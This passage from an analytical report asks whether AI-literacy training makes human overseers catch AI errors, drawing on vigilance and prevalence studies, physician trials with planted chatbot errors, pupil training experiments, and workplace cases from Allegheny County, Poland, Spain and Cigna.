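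Buser and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez. Screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of the artificial weapons at first but only 87% after half an hour, so their miss rate more than doubled. Detection stayed stable when screeners worked more slowly.

Both studies measured workload by the number of bags the screener had processed. That number can rise because the queue is long or because the screener rushes. The decline may therefore partly reflect how some people choose to work, in which case an employer could not prevent it just by shortening the queue.

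A much larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 artificial threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years. Detection fell slightly during sessions of about 20 minutes, even though these were within the legal limit, and it fell more steeply under a high workload. Working in a quiet room instead of at the checkpoint raised detection by 1.14 percentage points but did not stop the decline.

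The differences between screeners were far larger. By the study's estimates, a screener one standard deviation below average would detect about 80% of the artificial threats, and a screener one standard deviation above would detect about 92%. Latscha and colleagues conclude that better selection and training are more promising than a quieter room. The figures support selection more directly than training, because they show that some screeners are better than others but not that training would turn weaker screeners into stronger ones. An employer could use these differences only if it measured detection, as airports do.

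### The prevalence effect

An overseer whose performance never declines during a shift may still miss many errors. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, and it does not depend on how long someone has been working. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. In North American breast screening, only three or four in every 1,000 women are likely to have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

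Trained people can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with newly trained airport screeners, who searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, and the screeners detected them better when they were common. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* cites similar evidence that radiologists miss rare lesions more often than frequent ones. However, one study of chest X-rays found no such effect when the share of abnormal images varied between 2% and 28%.

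Wolfe and colleagues explain the effect with two thresholds. A searcher checks one suspicious spot after another and reports a target if the evidence there is strong enough. Otherwise, she continues until further searching no longer seems worthwhile. When targets are rare, she demands stronger evidence and gives up sooner. In some experiments, people also miss targets because they get so used to answering "nothing there" that they press the button too soon.

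Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, separates the ability to tell faults from sound cases from the willingness to report a fault. If *H* is the share of faults that someone reports and *F* is the share of sound cases that she wrongly reports, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means a stricter threshold for reporting. Suppose that a recruiter checks 1,000 AI rankings in a week and 10 are wrong, the same 1% error rate as in the earlier invented example. The table keeps his discrimination fixed at *d′* = 2.5 and changes only his threshold.

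| Threshold | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Sound rankings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*c* = 0) | 89% | 8.9 | 105 |
| Strict (*c* = 0.75) | 69% | 6.9 | 23 |

With the strict threshold, he misses 31% of the errors at both nine in the morning and five in the afternoon, so he shows no vigilance decrement. Being stricter may be reasonable, since catching two more errors would also mean 82 more false alarms. These would take a full working day to resolve if each took six minutes.

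A course that tells him to be more suspicious would move him from the strict row to the lenient one, so he would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. A course that teaches him what wrong rankings look like might raise *d′*, which would let him catch more errors without more false alarms. An employer that measures only how many rankings he rejects could not tell which change had occurred.

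The mammogram readers also became stricter about whom they recalled during a session, but they missed few or no extra cancers as a result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start with such a low threshold for recall that the women they later stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer. Someone who starts with a strict threshold may be less able to become stricter without missing more. Although the readers' detection rate held steady, about 19% of the cancers in the study came to light only after screening. Some of these will have grown later and not been visible at the time.

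The earlier calculation assumed that the recruiter's 72nd check was as careful as his first, and the mammogram readers examined many more cases than that with little or no decline in performance. The prevalence effect is a stronger reason to doubt his detection rate than any decline over time, because with an error rate of only 1%, he could miss a large share of the errors from the start.

Practice with frequent faults can help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having searchers work in pairs. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. In the experiment with airport screeners, the improvement carried over to the fifth set of bags, when weapons were rare again. An employer could arrange such practice sessions, which resemble the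 rehearsal that helped the students in Berlin. But the bursts also increased false alarms, so they may have changed people's threshold for reporting a target more than their skill at finding one. The screeners were also tested on only one further set of bags, which can't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks.

An overseer may see errors fairly often but rarely see a particular kind. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. The players were not professionals, but if the same is true at work, a recruiter who often corrects an AI for undervaluing career breaks could still miss a fault that turns up twice a year.

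### Searching and checking

The mammogram readers and airport screeners searched the images themselves, whereas an AI overseer usually starts with the system's answer, which is right most of the time. The 2024 mammography analysis used only the decisions of the first reader, who had no colleague's opinion to rely on, so it is less like oversight than it may seem.

The second readers were closer to overseers. In 30 of the 46 centres, they could look up the first reader's decision, although they were supposed to judge independently. If they had deferred to it, those centres might have found fewer cancers. On the trial's figures, the detection rate was about 0.88% both there and in the 16 centres that hid the first decision. This is mildly reassuring, but the centres were not randomly assigned, and it isn't clear how often the second readers looked.

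An automated aid can make a search worse. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices a simulated screening task in which an aid indicated, with 85% accuracy, whether a bag contained a weapon. Overall, they performed worse with the aid than without it. They had little training and only five or ten seconds per bag, so the result may not apply to experts. Trials with physicians test more directly how aids affect experts.

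There is less evidence about professionals who monitor a running system. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) measured the brain activity of professional air traffic controllers while they supervised a highly automated simulator for 45 minutes, and found that an index of their vigilance fell significantly. But the researchers built the index by comparing the first and last five minutes of a shorter session, so it may partly measure the passing of time. They also did not test whether the controllers missed more problems as the index fell.

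The comparison with office work therefore depends on how the employer arranges the task.

| Office task | Does the case wait? | Who sets the pace? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter judges each CV before seeing the AI's score | Yes | The recruiter | Mammogram reading |
| An analyst looks through a sample of last month's AI decisions for errors | Yes, but the decisions have already taken effect | The analyst | Mammogram reading, if she judges each case before seeing the decision |
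| A recruiter approves 200 scored applications by five o'clock | Yes, until the deadline | Mostly the employer | Busy baggage screening with an automated aid |
| An employee follows a chatbot's live conversations and steps in when it errs | No | The chatbot and its customers | Driving |
| A recruiter watches a dashboard while software sends out rejections | No | The software | Driving |

The steady performance of mammogram readers offers little reassurance about the last two tasks, because the people doing them can't make the cases wait. It is less clear whether the finding applies to the recruiter with a deadline. Giving him fewer applications should help him, as a slower flow of bags seems to help screeners. But it would not protect him from automation bias, which doesn't affect people who search without an automated aid.

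## Randomised trials: do professionals trained in AI still accept its errors?

Researchers can plant a mistake in an AI system's diagnosis and test how well a doctor handles it. These trials come closest to testing whether a recruiter who has taken an AI course will still approve a wrong ranking. Several use a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, which can justify a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

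### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and, if they chose, ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received recommendations without errors.

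According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians then marked each answer without knowing which group it came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
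|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they scored about 62% on the flawed ones, given their overall score of 73.3%. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Its errors can't have misled the rest, so the effect on those who read them was presumably larger.

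These physicians were better placed to catch errors than the drivers on Volvo's test track. They had minutes instead of seconds, knew the subject, and had spent 20 hours learning about the tool. They still did clearly worse when the tool was wrong.

### What trained physicians gain from the model

A course could also be worthwhile because it helps people use correct advice. The same researchers examined this in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. They randomly assigned trained physicians to have access to conventional resources alone or to a language model as well. Of the 60 who enrolled, 58 finished. Those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly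 ten minutes per case.

The model alone did better still, scoring 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians must therefore have failed to use a good deal of its correct advice, because they didn't ask for it, didn't believe it or didn't write it down. According to LUMS, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi said that these involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. An employer would want a course to teach people to recognise these cases, because overriding the model in the others tends to make the diagnosis worse.

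The trial in Pakistan ends by calling for AI education, which may well be right, but it cannot show how much training contributed to the 27.5 points, because both of its groups had the same education. An earlier trial with 50 physicians found no significant benefit from access to GPT-4 (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*), but the two trials differed in the model and the physicians as well as the training, and any of these differences could account for the contrast. The physicians in Pakistan also had a lot of room to improve, since they scored 42.6% without help.

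### Two groups that the error trial lacked

The trial with planted errors has the same limitation. To know whether training protects physicians, one would need to compare two gaps:

protection from training = gap among untrained physicians − gap among trained physicians

The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it did nothing, and if they would have lost only 10, because they trusted ChatGPT less to begin with, it did harm. The trial is good evidence that errors still hurt the work of trained physicians, which is enough to refute the claim that a 20-hour course makes oversight safe, but it provides no evidence that training is useless.

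The trial also had no group working without AI advice, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret than they look. In the three flawed cases, one group had wrong advice while the other had correct advice. Suppose a physician in the first group spotted all three errors and ignored them. She would still have had to diagnose those patients without the model's help, and would probably have scored lower than a colleague who had it. In the access trial, that help was worth 27.5 points. Losing it in three cases out of six would lower her average by

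27.5 × 3/6 ≈ 14 points

which is the gap that the researchers found. The close match is partly luck, since these were different physicians. The estimated 62% in the flawed cases is also well above the 42.6% that physicians scored without the model in the access trial, so the cases or the marking may have been easier. But the calculation shows that the gap alone can't tell us how often anyone accepted an error. Some of it may be automation bias and some of it simply the absence of good advice.

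The trial also can't show whether it mattered that the errors came from an AI. The same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have misled the physicians just as badly. Researchers could test this by giving some physicians the same errors under a colleague's name. If those physicians were misled as often, the problem would not be specific to automation. Employers might then get better results from general training in diagnosis, or from a rule that people reach their own view first, than from a course on how language models work.

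### Experience in the job

Other studies do include readings without AI, and they suggest that wrong advice is worse than no advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. When the AI's findings were false, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell only from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. The last result is encouraging, but with only nine readers in the study, it probably comes from about three people.

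An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference between experience levels. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

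| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. An employer that tested its radiologists only on those cases would conclude that they were equally good, and would discover the difference only after the AI made a mistake. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong.

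Job experience also helped outside radiology, though not always by much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged questions with the help of AI-generated labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' small advantage seems to come more from resisting bad advice than from being better at the task. People who had no suggestions made fewer mistakes on these questions than people who had wrong ones.

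The most reassuring result comes from a study of nearly 800 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which an AI tool helped diagnose skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the AI was wrong, explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, although they too had clinical knowledge. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners treat it as part of the evidence.

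In a crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears on MRI scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This frequently cited figure is a share of the errors that remained, not the share of the AI's mistakes that clinicians followed, so it could be high even if the AI had made them more accurate overall. If assistance cut their errors from 100 to 50, and 23 of the remaining 50 came from following the AI, the share would be 46% but patients would still be better off.

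None of these studies could assign experience at random, so radiologists who have stayed in the job for 20 years may have been more careful from the start. That matters for the theory but less for an employer choosing overseers, who only needs to know that the experienced ones make fewer mistakes. The evidence therefore supports selecting experienced overseers more clearly than it supports training people to oversee AI. It also concerns knowledge of the subject rather than knowledge of AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, those at a higher level of training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but that training was in radiology and took years.

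### Changing the task instead of the person

The skin study also found that physicians were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, particularly when the suggestion came with an explanation. This supports hiding the score from the recruiter until he has formed his own view. It is some of the better evidence for the job-design position, because the order affected how much physicians deferred even though their knowledge was the same.

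Not every change to the task works like this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. In one condition, participants followed correct advice in 67.8% of cases and overrode wrong advice in 43.8%. In another, they followed correct advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). The interface changed how willing people were to go along with the AI, but richer interfaces did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. An employer that looked at only one of these rates would mistake the change in willingness for an improvement or a decline in judgement.

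### Trials of the training itself

Researchers have to give training to some people and not to others to find out what it does. Most such studies have involved school pupils, so they provide little evidence about professionals, but they show how a course can go wrong.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The other, which pupils spent about four minutes reading, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. All the pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

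| | General text | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in the first row is small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in the second is statistically significant. In signal detection terms, the pupils seem to have lowered their threshold for rejecting advice without getting any better at recognising which advice to reject. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a lower *d′*, the measure of discrimination, for those who read the AI literacy text (about 0.4, against 0.7 for the others), but 36 pupils are too few to establish that it was lower.

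Half of the recommendations in this experiment were wrong, so extra suspicion did the pupils little harm. It would do the recruiter far more. If 10 of his 1,000 weekly rankings are wrong and a course changes his behavior as much as the text changed the pupils', he will catch 0.7 more errors a week but reject about 175 more sound rankings.

A four-minute text is a very weak form of training, and the pupils who read it did not report knowing significantly more about ChatGPT's limits than the others. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts worked. In Chiang and Yin (2021), people who were warned that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data relied less on its wrong advice. That warning described a specific weakness, which may be more useful than hearing that AI can be wrong. A five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both kinds of mistake.

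Training seems to work better when it includes more practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned why language models make mistakes, discussed faulty answers, and then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, starting from suggested prompts. The pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

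The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the defective prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often (74.4% and 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance). When trained pupils used a defective prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They seem to have become better at telling good from bad, not just more suspicious. The exercises came from different subjects, so the pupils must have learned something more general than particular answers.

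However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Clerc and colleagues also had to leave out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. Even the trained pupils accepted half of the bad prompts, although they had had only two days to forget what they had learned.

The result fits the Berlin experiments, in which practising with failures helped more than hearing about them. A lecture alone looks less promising. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do before working through cases with a chatbot, and they still did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one. But the 20-hour course in Pakistan may also have lacked practice with planned failures. LUMS says that the physicians in the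 access trial learned how to recognise when the AI gets things wrong, which could mean anything from a slide to a day of exercises. Supporters of training can therefore say that nobody has yet compared physicians who took the kind of course they recommend with physicians who took no course.

### AI literacy and confidence

A course might also make people too sure of themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logical problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They got about three more right than people who took the same test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The pattern held in a second study with 452 people, who earned money for judging their scores accurately.

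Fernandes and colleagues found a correlation between AI literacy and overrating one's work with AI, but they didn't train anyone. Their participants rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire after finishing the problems. Someone who overrates his answers is likely to overrate his knowledge of AI too, so overconfidence could explain the correlation. If knowing about AI does make people overrate the work they do with it, a trained recruiter may be less inclined to look at a ranking again.

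By contrast, Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who said they were extremely familiar with it. This is also a correlation. People who work with AI may learn to distrust it, or sceptical people may read more about it.

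Questionnaires may be a poor way to find out who will catch an error. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their own understanding did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a course in which people played the role of a language model, and those who took it scored higher on an AI literacy scale than those who did not (55.2 against 51.4). The differences were largest on data literacy and programming AI, but there was no significant difference on the two questions about recognising AI persuasion and its influence, which are closer to what an overseer needs. An employer could run a course and see scores rise without learning whether its recruiters catch wrong rankings.

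### Six cases in 75 minutes

Written cases differ from daily oversight in ways that could make the trials' results too pessimistic or too optimistic. They leave out many of the safeguards that protect patients. A physician treating a real patient can examine him again, order a test, ask a colleague or wait a day, and she has more reason to be careful than someone assessing an invented case.

A little evidence comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot beforehand with notes on patients who hadn't. A computer classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the model's output. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a physician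 who accepts a correct assessment may write just what she would have written anyway. Testing whether physicians accept wrong assessments requires knowing which assessments were wrong.

The trials' results may be too optimistic, mainly because errors can be much rarer at work. In Pakistan, half of the advice given to one group was wrong, and in Dratsch's experiment 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. People who meet an error every few cases have a good chance of noticing one and becoming suspicious of the rest. The recruiter with two bad rankings in 200 sees far fewer errors, and the prevalence effect makes him more likely to miss those that do occur.

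Researchers plant so many errors because studying rare ones would require far more cases. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice faced 66 flawed cases between them. With an error rate of 1%, they would have had to work through 6,600 cases to meet as many, which would take 1,375 hours at 12.5 minutes each. The errors would also barely affect the average, since a loss of 28 points in one case out of 100 lowers the mean score by 0.28 points, far less than the gain that the access trial found from using the model. A hospital could reasonably decide to use the AI based on those figures, but it would learn almost nothing from its average score about how well its physicians catch errors.

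The trials are also short. The physicians in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes, and the French pupils took their test two days after the workshop. In the Boston field trial, the drivers trained on the system's limits became more distracted only after two weeks, so a test in the first week would have made the training look successful.

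## Workplace records: how staff and employers treat AI outputs

Staff in some organisations have reviewed automated outputs as part of their job for years. The organisations' records cover thousands of real decisions, which staff made with a full workload and no researcher watching. But usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong, so the records show how often staff disagreed with the outputs but not how often they should have. A software fault in Pennsylvania is a rare case in which the wrong outputs are known.

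### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports a child in danger to Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that shows the screener a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records to estimate the risk that the child will later enter care or be reported again. If the predicted risk of entering care reaches 18, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

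After the launch, some database queries behind the score wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. The county disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out which scores the screeners should have seen, then compared the displayed and corrected scores with the decisions on 11,802 reports. Researchers could not ethically show screeners wrong scores on purpose, but the fault created much the same conditions. Two reports could display the same score when one should have scored higher, and screeners who simply followed the display would have treated both alike.

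| Reports | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

Screeners investigated reports with understated risk scores about twice as often as other reports in the same displayed range. The home visits that followed suggest they were right to do so. In that range, more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed risk of entering care was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate a high-risk report as when it was labeled correctly.

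Screeners did less well when the score was too high. They clearly held back only in the highest band, and they still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those reports would probably have looked worrying without the label, so the figure doesn't measure the label's effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found roughly the reverse among Maryland judges, who discounted mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may be best at catching the errors they already worry about, and screeners have good reason to worry most about leaving a child in danger.

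The screeners seem to have used the tool's score without relying on it completely, so ignoring the tool probably doesn't explain why they appeared to perform well. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the share of high-risk reports it investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Part of that rise may come from the need for a supervisor's approval.

They could do this because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the history missing from the score was still correct. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, and suggest that these newer screeners may need training in using the other sources. That training would be more in child welfare than in AI, and an employer might have to keep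 giving it as the staff who worked without the tool retire.

The study is the best evidence so far that professionals can catch an algorithm's errors in their ordinary work, but it covers only one kind of error, faulty scores that conflicted with facts the screener could look up. If the tool had weighed correct facts badly, screeners would have had no such conflict to notice. The study would not have detected that failure either, because its "correct" score is the one the same model would have produced with the right data.

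### Near-automatic acceptance in Poland and Spain

Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. About a third ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job programmes, and they could not appeal. Counsellors could change a person's profile, so they were the main safeguard against mistakes.

Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Official data cited in Tarkowski's *Poland* also put the share below 1%. The ministry's handbook and training materials told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't match his answers. This taught them to look for dishonest clients rather than mistakes by the algorithm. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the system lacked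 a proper basis in statute, and the government withdrew it the following year.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported her partner will suffer further violence, and the result guides how much protection she gets. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that they can raise but not lower. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the police train officers to overrule the system when the evidence calls for it, but that officers accept its score about 95% of the time. The interior ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025.

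### What an override rate can't show

It is tempting to read 0.58% as proof that the Polish counsellors were rubber stamps. But an override rate, like a crash rate, depends on the machine as well as on the people overseeing it:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that the overseer changes) + (share that are right × share of those that he changes)

The records are consistent with the counsellors correcting nearly every error, if the algorithm was wrong in 0.6% of cases, or at most one in 17, if it was wrong in 10%. Spain's 95% agreement rate has the further problem that officers who think a risk level is too high cannot lower it and are recorded as agreeing.

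In Poland, it isn't clear what would make a profile wrong. The ministry had adjusted the formula until it divided people among the three groups in roughly the proportions the ministry wanted, so there was no independent fact about which group a person belonged in.

The Polish records also miss much of what the counsellors did. The algorithm used 24 answers, and the counsellor entered 16 of them after an interview. The form had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to finding work, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person if the problem was the lack of an address, or poor job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Staff in the same office might instead make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors who can choose the answers have less need to override the result. In interviews for a later study, *When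 a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to overrule it openly, but sometimes worked around it.

Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many were able and willing to do so. They lacked time and encouragement. In 2014, there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and by December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Accepting the result took no extra effort, but changing it required a written justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. The ministry could therefore check on counsellors who changed results, but had no similar way to find those who accepted them too readily.

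The extra step can't be the whole explanation, because screeners in Allegheny County declined to investigate about a third of the reports labelled mandatory even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. But they had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history, while a Polish counsellor had a few minutes with a stranger, often in a shared office. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, groups the influences on its overseers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training mainly affects professionalism, while an employer or a ministry decides much of the rest.

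### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

A high override rate can be just as misleading. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an online experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. This was not a record of their daily work, but they chose job applicants or assessed borrowers for a living, which brings the experiment close to the recruiter's task.

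Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured whether they repaid money entrusted to them. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

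- 460 professionals decided without AI.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans.

The researchers told the third group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. This group still followed its AI as readily as the second group followed the fair one. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led people to choose fewer Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality.

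This happened even though the professionals often rejected the AI's advice. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals did not reject the discriminatory part of the advice in particular, so enough of it got through to change who was hired. A manager who saw recruiters reject nearly half of the software's clearest recommendations would nevertheless think them admirably independent.

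The experiment is further evidence that a warning is not enough, even when it names the exact fault, although it too had no unwarned comparison group. The professionals also had less information than the screeners in Pennsylvania, since they couldn't read a CV or speak to an applicant. Most of them would also have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one.

That last feature may be the most realistic. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants discussed how they would act at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. A course could provide that guidance, but only the employer can tell staff whether their decisions were right, and it also decides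 whether a recruiter who delays a hire on fairness grounds is thanked or reprimanded.

### When the employer wants speed

The case for workplace oversight depends on employers using their powers to make staff careful, but they may prefer to make them fast. After the Polish reform, job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, so it made sense for counsellors to work towards whatever was measured. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she had counsellors give training to the clients most likely to find work anyway, because this raised the figures and earned everyone a bonus.

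A more extreme example comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how Cigna's doctors rejected claims. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject a batch of such claims without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

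At that speed, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent six minutes on each claim, as a full check takes in the recruiter's invented working day, they would have needed 30,000 hours. No course in automation bias could have given them that time. They were qualified and far better trained than most people who will oversee AI, but the process gave them almost no opportunity to use what they knew.

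Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But a patient whose claim is rejected after treatment may have to pay the bill, so these points don't answer the complaint about oversight. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

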